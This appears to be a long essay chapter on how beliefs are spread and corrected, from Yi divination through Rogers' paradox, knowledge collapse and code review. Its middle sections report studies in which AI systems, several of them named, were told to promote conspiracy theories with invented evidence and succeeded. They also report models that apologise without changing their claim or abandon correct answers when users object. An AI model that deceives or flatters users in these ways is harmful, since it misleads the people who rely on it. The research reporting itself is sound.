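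The Yi have a way of checking a diviner's advice, but it always ends in approval. One diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk in water to decide which animal to sacrifice for a sick person. A client who doubts the advice can ask another diviner to burn a sheep's shoulder blade and read the cracks for a sign that the sacrifice will succeed. If the sign is bad, the client starts again and continues until a good sign appears. Nobody in this process compares the advice with what happens to patients.

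Hong and Henrich built a computer model in which each generation learns from its own experience and from what others report and do. In the model, people overestimated how well a practice worked when others under-reported its failures. Failures might go unreported because diviners advertise their successes, believers remember what fits their expectations, and admitting a failure may look like disrespect for the custom. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) applies a similar idea to medicine.

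If the client in the earlier example hears about all ten consultations, five right and five wrong, her confidence in divination falls from 95% to 74%. If three of the five failures go unreported, she hears of five successes and two failures, and her confidence should rise to 97%. She has reasoned correctly from what she heard, even though the oracle did no better than chance.

Other people's actions can also mislead. Someone with a serious illness may pay a diviner even if she doubts the diviner can help. If a cure is worth ten times the fee, paying makes sense whenever she thinks the chance of success is above 10%. Her neighbours see her pay but can't tell whether she thinks the chance is 15% or 90%. If they take the payment as a sign of firm belief, they become more confident than she is, and their children then copy them.

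Many of the villagers now prefer hospitals. They told Hong and Henrich that modern medicine visibly works and that doctors can see inside the body with scanners. The source-reliability model predicts this kind of correction, in which a rival authority gains trust through results that outsiders can judge. The correction is still incomplete, because local doctors complained that some patients with appendicitis went to a healer first and reached hospital only after it had become acute.

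Hong and Henrich point out that Japan and China had practised divination for millennia before they adopted Western science, which they did at first largely because of its military success. Most people who gave up divination never tested it themselves. They deferred to scientists, who record failures as well as successes.

### Remedies that spread because people stay ill

A bad treatment can spread even if everyone who uses it judges it honestly. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models remedies that sick people copy from one another. Observers copy a remedy without judging whether it works, because they can't easily tell whether the other person has the same illness or would have recovered anyway. Users judge it by their own progress and are more likely to give it up if it isn't helping.

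In the simplest version, people demonstrate a remedy only while they are ill. They stop using a remedy that works once it cures them, but they stay ill for longer with a useless one, so more observers see them using it.

In one of the model's settings, each sick user converts 12 observers a year, and an untreated illness lasts two months on average, so users recover at a rate of six a year. If users of a useless remedy also give it up out of impatience at a rate of three a year, they stop using it at a total rate of nine a year, and each converts 12/9, or 1.33, people. If a good remedy doubles the recovery rate to 12 a year and its users give it up at a rate of only one a year, each converts 12/13, or 0.92, people. The useless remedy spreads because each user recruits more than one other, while the good remedy dies out.

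The result depends on how long people persist with a remedy. If users of the useless remedy gave it up three times as fast, each would convert only 0.8 people, and it would die out too. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people persist longer when social norms favour a traditional remedy or when it was hard to learn. An authority who tells patients to persevere would have the same effect. This may be good advice for a treatment that takes months to work, but patients can't tell from the advice alone whether theirs is one.

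Effective remedies spread more when people keep recommending them after recovery, because a quick cure no longer stops people from showing the remedy to others. They also spread more when the illness returns, because people who keep using an effective remedy get repeated chances to show it to others. The model therefore applies best to illnesses that people have once and stop talking about afterwards. It also ignores doctors and clinical trials, so it describes how a remedy can spread when nobody compares treated patients with untreated ones.

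Laboratory experiments can make correction look easier than it is in such communities. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that participants in most experiments on how practices improve over time get immediate, accurate feedback on how well they did. Sick villagers and most patients elsewhere do not get such feedback.

### When leaders change their minds

When an authority reverses a claim, people who believed it on that authority lose their reason for the belief and gain a reason against it. A patient who knows nothing about a drug becomes 95% sure it is safe when her doctor, who she thinks is right 95% of the time, says so. The critic in the first example would lower this to 89%. If the doctor says that she has looked again and the drug is unsafe, the patient should be only 5% sure it is safe, provided she thinks the new verdict takes account of everything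 behind the old one. If she gives the two verdicts equal weight, she should be 50% sure.

For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard surveyed the same Danish voters five times around two occasions when parties suddenly changed their positions on major welfare issues. The parties' supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier views.

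This is good evidence that people can hold an opinion firmly and still change it, but it is limited as evidence about correction. The supporters were judging policies, which are partly a matter of values, and some may have found the parties' reasons for changing persuasive. The result also doesn't show that followers move towards the truth, since they would presumably have moved just as readily if their party had exchanged a good policy for a bad one. Correcting a belief of this kind depends on persuading the leader, who may have built a career on it.

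Followers also respond to arguments that their leaders reject. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave 4,531 American partisans messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments had about as much effect on participants who learned that their leader disagreed as on those who weren't told.

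Supporters can respond to an argument and still end up further from the policy it favours. If the argument moves them five points towards the policy while their leader's opposition moves them eight points away, they end up three points further from it than before. An observer might conclude that they refused to listen, although the argument moved them as far as it would have without the leader. These partisans behaved more as the total evidence view recommends than as the preemption view does, since the leader's word did not replace their other reasons.

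The experiment seems to conflict with the source-reliability model, in which believers discount a critic because he disagrees with them. But the model's critic only denies the claim, while the partisans in the experiment read arguments, which people can partly judge without trusting the source. The experiment also showed everyone the arguments, which many partisans would never read outside a laboratory.

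### AI systems as correctors

Belief in conspiracy theories is hard to correct because believers can treat official denials as part of the plot. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for it, and then had GPT-4 argue against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

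If people changed their minds because they considered the AI system an impartial authority, this would be deference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested that possibility and several others in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, by changing one feature of the conversations at a time. The conversations still worked when the researchers:

- told participants beforehand that the AI system would try to change their minds;
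- presented the exchange as a debate;
- told the system to inform people instead of persuading them;
- roughly halved the length of its replies;
- replaced the conversation with a single message written for that participant.

The only change that greatly weakened the effect was telling the system to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. In that condition it still told them that the theory was false, so the effect should have stayed strong if participants had simply been deferring to its verdict.

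The same approach has worked on theories only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments run just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who discussed their theory with an AI system ended up believing it less than people who discussed something else with an AI system or read a fixed sheet of facts. There was some evidence that they also believed less in other conspiracy theories one to two months later, but only in some of the analyses.

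These results count against the view that conspiracy believers don't respond to evidence, but they don't rule out that deference played a part. For example, someone might think that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. The AI system tells him that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts. He can see for himself why this answers his argument, but unless he looks up the fact about steel, he still defers to the system on it.

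### Persuading people of falsehoods

If people accept an AI system's factual claims on trust, false ones should persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI system that argued for or against it. Afterwards, the researchers told the deceived participants that the system had misled them, and those participants had a further conversation that corrected the false claims.

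The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the system argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version promoted the theories as readily and about as successfully. One participant was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the conversation, which included invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. The correction then lowered this to 10%.

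Truth had some advantage in producing large changes of belief. When the system argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. But participants couldn't reliably tell when the system was misleading them. Compared with the system that argued against a theory, they rated the one that promoted it as more informative, with stronger arguments, and about as unbiased. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, which suggests that trust in the source matters even when the source offers evidence.

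When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11.0. This was partly because the system sometimes ended up arguing against the theory when it had to stick to facts. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Of four newer models allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief considerably. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

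Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last study, they wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments for and against a theory had similar effects on belief, but arguments against it changed the posts a great deal, while arguments for it changed them little. These participants came to believe a theory without wanting to post about it, whereas an earlier section considered people who profess beliefs they don't really hold. Their reluctance may slow the spread of falsehoods, but friends who could correct the belief may never learn of it.

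AI systems can now change people's opinions more effectively than skilled human speakers can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. They moved people's views on British policies by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

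Speed explains much of this lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. Supplying many relevant facts makes AI systems good at correcting people, but it also makes factual errors hard to notice, because people can't check 300 words of claims before the next 300 arrive.

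### Whether people revise what an AI system told them

Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane argued in *How AI Can Distort Human Beliefs* (2023) that beliefs people get from AI systems may be unusually hard to revise. People tend to ask questions when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to influence. They learn most readily from sources that seem confident and knowledgeable, and chatbots usually sound confident. Once they have an answer, their curiosity fades, so they stop looking for information that might correct it.

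The experiments on conspiracy theories seem to contradict this. In the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the false belief was easy to remove. The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, which left people 5.8 points below where they had started. But it came within minutes, before anyone had repeated the belief to friends or acted on it. The participants had also started out unsure about the theory, so they had no long-standing commitment to it.

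More importantly, the correction was more like an authority reversing itself than an outsider criticizing it. The researchers who had provided the AI system told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the same system then explained how. The voters Slothuus and Bisgaard studied also changed their minds readily when the source of their opinion did. The experiment shows little about how participants would respond if a stranger challenged the belief a month later.

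The experiment also doesn't test the mechanism Kidd and Birhane describe. They expect people to stop looking for corrections, but participants didn't have to look for one. A better test would give people a false answer to a question of their own, leave them alone for some weeks, and see how many came across the truth and accepted it. This would raise ethical problems, since participants would spend those weeks believing something false. Without such a test, Kidd and Birhane's claim is plausible for beliefs that nobody challenges, but the evidence is against it for beliefs based on a claim that the source promptly retracts.

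### Models that give way to users

AI systems can also need correcting, and may withdraw an answer when a user objects to it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to such objections. They asked 14 models questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged each answer with prepared objections, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". This produced 32,340 replies.

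The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in under 2%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Larger and newer models were not consistently more likely than small ones to keep their claims. In an earlier study by Philippe Laban and colleagues, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when the user merely asked whether they were sure, and became less accurate as a result.

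Whether a model that yields easily is open to correction depends on which answers it gives up. Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a user disputes every answer. The table shows three ways the model might respond.

| | Right answers it gives up | Wrong answers it gives up | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| Yields equally often either way | 40% | 40% | 580 |
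| Yields mostly when wrong | 5% | 60% | 915 |

The model that yields equally often whether it is right or wrong does far worse than the one that never yields, and 90% of the answers it withdraws were right. Only the model that yields mostly when it is wrong benefits from the objections. We can't tell from Alnasser and colleagues' results which models do this, because about 96% of the initial answers to their factual questions were correct, which left few mistakes to give up, and the objections contained no new evidence.

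When a user objects without giving evidence, an accurate model should become less confident but rarely change its answer. The same is true of the dermatologist in the earlier example, who was right in 79% of her disagreements with the patient. If the patient adds that the mole has bled, the model should reconsider, because that is new information about the mole. A model is correctable if it responds to such facts rather than to how forcefully the user objects.

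The models' polite replies also made it hard to tell whether they had changed their answers. They apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with her in 85% of replies. A third of all replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the claim stayed the same. A user who reads "I apologise" as an admission of error may therefore think the answer has been corrected when it hasn't. The models apologised in 23% of replies to the mildest objections and 42% of replies to the strongest.

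The models also did not often give users a way to settle the dispute. They offered reasoning in 56% of replies but named a source, such as a health agency, in only 12%. Health advice was a partial exception, since the models referred the user to someone else, often a doctor, in 57% of replies about health.

When a chatbot rightly retracts a claim, the correction usually applies only to that conversation. A doctor who learns from one patient that a drug has a side effect can warn the next, but a chatbot that accepts the same correction will usually give the next user its original answer, because conversations don't normally change the underlying model. To correct the answer for everyone, the developer has to learn of the mistake and fix it in a later version.

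People who received the old answer may not hear about the correction. The Danish parties changed their positions in public, so their supporters could follow them. But someone who asked a model about a drug last year will learn that the developer has corrected it only if she asks again, and if Kidd and Birhane are right, she has little inclination to. When car makers discover a faulty brake, they write to the owners. Developers that store people's conversations could in principle do something similar for dangerous medical errors, though they would first have to find out which answers were wrong.

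## Whether easy answers reduce the checking that keeps them accurate

Before a developer can correct an AI system's answer, someone has to discover that it is wrong. Often this will be someone who looked into the matter independently, and easy answers give people less reason to do that. Checking is a public good, so people already do too little of it. Researchers have modelled how much people check when they can copy instead, and some newer models include AI systems that learn from their users. Studies of websites, doctors and programmers provide some evidence on whether these models are right.

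### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that being able to copy others can leave a population no better off than if everyone worked things out alone. Suppose the doctors in a region need to know which antibiotic works against a common infection, and the answer occasionally changes as bacteria become resistant. In each round, every doctor either checks or copies. Checkers run tests, which take effort but always give the right answer. Copiers avoid that effort by adopting the answer that a randomly chosen doctor used in the previous round. If the right answer has just changed, every copied answer is wrong. Over time, doctors switch to whichever method leaves them better off.

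*Model 18*, an online tutorial, covers a more general version in which checkers sometimes fail. The derivation is short if checkers never fail. Suppose a doctor gains 1 for being right and loses *c* for each check. Let *u* be the probability that the answer changes between rounds, *x* the share of doctors who copy, and *q* the average share who are right.

All the checkers are right. A copier is right if the doctor she copied was right and the answer has not changed since, which has probability (1 − *u*)*q*. The share of all doctors who are right is therefore

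*q* = (1 − *x*) + *x*(1 − *u*)*q*.

A checker's payoff is 1 − *c*, and a copier's average payoff is (1 − *u*)*q*. Doctors stop switching when the two are equal, so

*q* = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *u*).

Replacing (1 − *u*)*q* with 1 − *c* in the first equation gives *q* = 1 − *xc*, so

*x* = (1 − *q*) / *c*.

If the answer has a 10% chance of changing and a check uses up 30% of the benefit of being right, *q* is 0.7/0.9, or 78%, and *x* is 0.22/0.3, or 74%. The table also shows what happens when a check uses up 50%.

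| Cost of a check | Doctors who copy | Doctors who are right | Average payoff | Average payoff if nobody copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 78% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 89% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

Copying saves most doctors the effort of checking, but on average they end up no better off. The first few copiers nearly always copy a checker, so they are right 90% of the time without that effort. Their success leads more doctors to copy, and copiers increasingly copy one another's outdated answers. Doctors keep switching to copying until the losses from its mistakes equal the effort it saves. If the effort of a check offsets 30% of the value of a right answer, only the 26% of doctors who check are right just after the correct answer changes. In the next round 45% are right, because some copiers have copied a checker, and it takes three more rounds to get back to 78%.

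In the same equations, suppose that the effort of copying at first takes away 10% of the benefit, perhaps because a doctor has to find a colleague and ask. Then 56% of doctors copy and 89% are right. If a chatbot makes copying effortless, 74% copy and 78% are right, but the average payoff stays at 70%. Making checks easier works much better. If copying is effortless and the effort of checking takes away 15% of the benefit instead of 30%, only 37% of doctors copy, 94% are right, and the average payoff rises to 85%.

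Copying can even make a population worse off. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated individuals who lived on a grid and could copy their neighbours. Copying sometimes spread even though it made the average payoff lower than if everyone had checked. In other conditions it raised the average, so Rogers' finding that copying leaves the average unchanged depends on his assumption that people mix freely.

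### Copying first and checking afterwards

People can copy an answer first and check only if the result disappoints them, a strategy that Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed in *Critical social learning* (2007). If all the doctors do this and always notice when a copied answer is wrong, they need to check only just after the answer changes, and everyone ends each round with the right answer. If checking takes effort worth 30% of the payoff from a right answer, the average payoff is 97%. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying, and that it does better than the other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort than checking, or the world changes very quickly. *rogers paradox a solution* simulated the strategy, and its users came to make up almost the whole population.

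The strategy assumes that people can tell when a behaviour is wrong even if they don't know what would be right, as Rendell and colleagues state. That assumption is reasonable for someone who follows a friend's directions and ends up in a field, but it fails for the man who takes a pill to prevent a heart attack and for a client whose diviner's failures go unreported.

The table shows what happens in the antibiotic example if every doctor copies first but notices only some of the wrong answers.

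| Wrong answers that doctors notice | Doctors who are right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 91% | 88% |
| 20% | 71% | 69% |
| 10% | 53% | 51% |

Critical copying works well even if doctors miss half their mistakes. If they notice fewer than about one in five, they would do better to check everything. In Rogers' model, some of them would then switch to checking, which would bring the average payoff back to 70%. But Rogers was modelling evolution, in which individuals with worse habits leave fewer offspring whether or not they notice their mistakes. A doctor who can't see her mistakes also can't see that checkers do better, so she has no reason to switch. The average payoff can therefore stay below 70%, which is worse than Rogers' paradox.

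For comparison, people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected only one in five of the chatbot's wrong answers, though they might notice a larger share of its ordinary, less tempting mistakes.

### An AI system that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a simulation of 1,000 people. After each round, the system's accuracy becomes the population's average, much as a language model learns from what people have written. People can consult the system without penalty. They can also investigate for themselves, which succeeds about 63% of the time.

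The AI system did not improve the population's understanding of the world in the long run, even when it was easier to consult than other people or easier to copy accurately. In this version, the penalty for investigating is a lower chance of success, so the share of people who are right stays the same instead of falling as it did in the antibiotic example.

Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. In one, people couldn't use the AI system when it was likely to do worse than their own investigation. They relied on it much less, but the population ended up no better informed. In another, people saw the system's answer and could decide to investigate instead, which raised the population's accuracy. But the formula for this remedy counts a person as right if either the system or her own investigation is right, so with a system that is right 58% of the time, she would be right 84% of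 the time. A real user would do that well only if she recognised every wrong answer, so this remedy relies on the same assumption as critical copying.

Another version of the simulation included loss of skill. Each time someone consulted the AI system, the success rate of their own investigations fell by a tenth, so after seven consultations it was less than half of what it had been. The population then did worse than critical copiers whose skills stayed intact. It recovered when people could also learn from other people, which was more demanding but didn't reduce their skills. They gradually moved away from the AI system because those who learned from people survived more often, whereas real users would have to notice that their skills were declining.

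### Knowledge collapse

Checking can also produce knowledge that the checker was not looking for. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis may learn something that helps other doctors. In their working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a model around this by-product. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from knowledge of a particular case. Good decisions need both, and each makes the other more useful.

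In the model, people who make an effort learn about their own case and add a little to their community's general knowledge. An AI system that gives accurate advice about particular cases gives them less reason to make that effort. Doing less makes sense for each person, since the advice is good and the lost contribution would mostly have helped others. But general knowledge then declines, which makes effort even less rewarding. If people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. A more accurate AI system can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though it helps everyone who uses it today.

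A small example shows how the decline could reinforce itself. Suppose general knowledge is measured from 0 to 1, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and people's efforts add 0.08 a year. The stock stays at 0.8 because people add as much as is lost. If an AI system halves their effort, the stock falls towards 0.4. But suppose people also need a stock of at least 0.5 to learn anything useful from a case. After about 14 years the stock drops below 0.5, people stop trying, and it falls towards zero. For most of those 14 years, the decline would look slow and limited.

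The result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured this, and that it probably varies between fields. Professional duty or curiosity may keep some people working hard however good the advice becomes. People freed from routine cases may also put their effort into harder problems and add more to general knowledge than before. If they do this often enough, the model's central mechanism fails.

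According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the analysis supports a temporary moratorium on AI systems that give such advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The case for a cap is weak at present, because it would give today's patients worse advice to prevent a decline that nobody has measured. Better ways of pooling what people learn also make collapse less likely in the model, and they help people immediately. For instance, hospitals could publish the cases in which a doctor found that an AI system's diagnosis was wrong.

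### Counting the same evidence again and again

An AI system that learns from its users may also repeat their opinions back to them as if these were new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models users who each measure an unknown quantity in every round, with random error. The AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result, which the users treat as independent of their own opinions even though it is partly made up of them. The system then learns from their revised beliefs. Members of an echo chamber can also mistake their own repeated opinions for independent evidence.

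Suppose an AI system has 100 users. It gives each user's belief 10% of the weight that the user claims for it, and each user discounts the system's report the same way. One user's piece of evidence then comes back to each of the 100 users at 1% of its original weight (10% of 10%), so its total weight after the round trip is the same as before. With slightly more trust, the total grows on every trip. If it grows by 10% a trip, it reaches 117 times the original weight after 50 trips. New measurements arrive too slowly to offset this growth, so the group becomes increasingly certain of a value that depends mostly on its earliest measurements.

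Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the weight of evidence doesn't grow, and never reaches it if the weight grows. The second result rules out only an exact match, so the group could still settle on a value very close to the truth. The threshold for growth depends on how the AI system combines beliefs. If it averages its 100 users' reports, so that each counts for 1%, evidence gains weight only if users trust the system's stated confidence more than their own. Users may do this with a chatbot they regard as an expert, but the condition is much stronger than 10% trust in each direction.

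They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, which repeatedly consulted another copy about topics such as population decline. In one case, opinions began in two camps and were nearly identical after 200 rounds. But copies of one model may converge more easily than people do. In real conversations with GPT models, they found that users' messages sometimes became less diverse after the release of a new version, and that the drop lasted. In other cases, diversity increased. Less diverse messages are consistent with lock-in, but they don't show that anyone came to believe something false, and people may have started using the new version for different tasks.

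How often such a system should learn from people is also unclear. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, an AI system that updated too rarely harmed the population because its answers went out of date. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that when a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Systems trained on one topic or community did reliably improve learning. The findings on update speed could both hold if fast updating keeps answers current but gives people less time to gather evidence that didn't come from the system.

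### If the AI system can investigate

In the basic versions of these models, the AI system depends on people for new general knowledge. Current systems can also run programs, search for new documents and produce proofs that a computer can check. In the antibiotic example, if an AI system tests the bacteria again in every round and is right 95% of the time, all the doctors can copy it and they will be right 95% of the time, even if none of them checks anything.

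The three models don't all respond to this change in the same way.

| | AI system learns only from people | AI system also investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | No long-run gain in collective understanding | Large gain if its investigations are cheap and usually succeed; loss if they often fail and users don't check |
| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | General knowledge can fall to zero | It can still collapse, but to a level above zero, unless the AI system's data fully replace human effort |
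| Qiu and colleagues | Lock-in if trust is above the threshold | Still lock-in above the threshold if the system keeps learning from users as before |

Rogers' paradox depends most on the assumption that the AI system only copies. Knowledge collapse becomes milder if the system can do more than copy, and Kallel and El Louadi are right that the basic model makes the outcome look worse by assuming AI can't produce general knowledge. Lock-in is the most persistent, because the general theorem already allows every participant to make measurements, and its threshold depends only on how much they trust one another. To escape lock-in, the system would have to give less weight to beliefs that its users may have taken from it. Qiu and colleagues consider the effect of independent AI abilities and human fact-checking an open question.

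An AI system that investigates well still needs to be checked. If the accuracy of the system that tests bacteria fell from 95% to 60%, the doctors would do better to run their own tests, but they would learn of the drop only if somebody was still running tests to compare with its answers.

### Questions people stop asking in public

In the knowledge-collapse model, people contribute less to shared knowledge as AI advice improves. The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. That drop is measured against similar platforms and places where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general decline in such websites can't easily explain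 it. The number has continued to fall. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

These figures show that people moved away from places where strangers could see and correct an answer. When someone posts a wrong answer on Stack Overflow, any reader who knows better can say so, and later readers benefit. A correction in a private conversation with a chatbot usually helps only one user.

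But the figures don't show that people check less overall. Programmers can test a chatbot's code by running it, and they may discuss the results on their company's internal pages, where researchers can't count those discussions. Kallel and El Louadi accept that no count from a single website can distinguish a real loss of knowledge from a move to places that are harder to observe. The figures also don't show that programmers now hold more false beliefs. Showing that would require testing what they know.

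### Doctors working without AI assistance

People who stop checking may become worse at it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. It measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors in four centres found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the two groups of patients were alike, then in about one of every 17 patients examined, doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found at least one.

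The difference is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody assigned the doctors at random to work with or without the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. A doctor used to the software may still know what an adenoma looks like but search less carefully when the software is unavailable.

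The study also does not show how well doctors check the software while using it, because it covers only examinations without AI. A hospital that always has the software available might still benefit overall if the software finds enough extra adenomas. Randomised trials suggested that it does find more, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on this.

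Trainees may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result, but software that points out growths could plausibly teach a beginner what to look for. If so, the simulation by Collins and colleagues, in which every consultation reduces skill, would apply only to some users.

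Evidence from outside medicine is weaker. In a laboratory study by Kosmyna and colleagues, most people who had written essays with a language model couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards, and they did worse than others when they later wrote without the model. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists disagree about what its brain measurements mean.

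### Programmers with twice as much code to review

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked what. Programmers usually submit a code change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at one company through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company came close after ten months, when it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

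Each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. But neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the number of fixes after merging rose.

This may mean that the lost human review wasn't worth much. If automated reviewers catch most mistakes, a human review adds less accuracy than it used to, and by the rule in the first section it may no longer be worth the effort. But developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 changes had serious faults before the company adopted AI, and that developers noticed half of them. They would have reversed 20 changes, or 2%, and left 20 faults in place. If 8% of 2,000 changes were faulty afterwards and developers noticed a quarter of them, they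 would have reversed 40 changes, which is still 2%, and left 120 faults in place. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but a flat rate of reversals doesn't rule it out.

The company was also unusual in giving its developers unlimited access to AI tools, and He and colleagues think its gains are closer to an upper limit than to the industry average. The size of AI's effect on output is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

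Studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, disagree about how much people review AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects. When there were reviews, AI agents wrote 72% of the comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review, and that those from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster than those from core members. But some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

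Other figures suggest a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted its analysis by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors reflects who they are.

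Reviewers may also spend longer on the AI-written code they examine. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or code that needed more repairs. The analysis leaves out changes that nobody reviewed, so the share of code that people check could still have fallen.

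None of these studies measures the share of wrong answers that people notice, which is the quantity that matters most in the model of critical copying. A company could measure it by planting known faults in some pull requests, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before anyone uses the code. If the share fell as AI wrote more of the code, the company would know that its checking had weakened, even if its rate of reversals stayed flat.

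## Whether agreement among sources shows that they are right

People who can't check an answer can still ask several sources and see whether they agree. In the example of the patient and the dermatologist, their agreement raised the probability that the dermatologist was right from 90% to 95%. That gain depended on their errors being independent. If sources copy one another or tend to make the same mistakes, agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than one source's answer.

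### Followers and independent experts

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If he makes a claim and 1,000 followers repeat it, they give a listener no further reason to accept it, because they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. This holds even though the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru. Similarly, a listener learns nothing new from the fourth person to repeat a rumour if all four passed on the same story.

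The argument can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that expert X has asserted a claim and expert Y then agrees. The listener should multiply her odds on the claim by

P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false).

The table shows the result for a listener who is already 80% sure of the claim because X asserted it.

| How Y forms an opinion | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Listener's new confidence |
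|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
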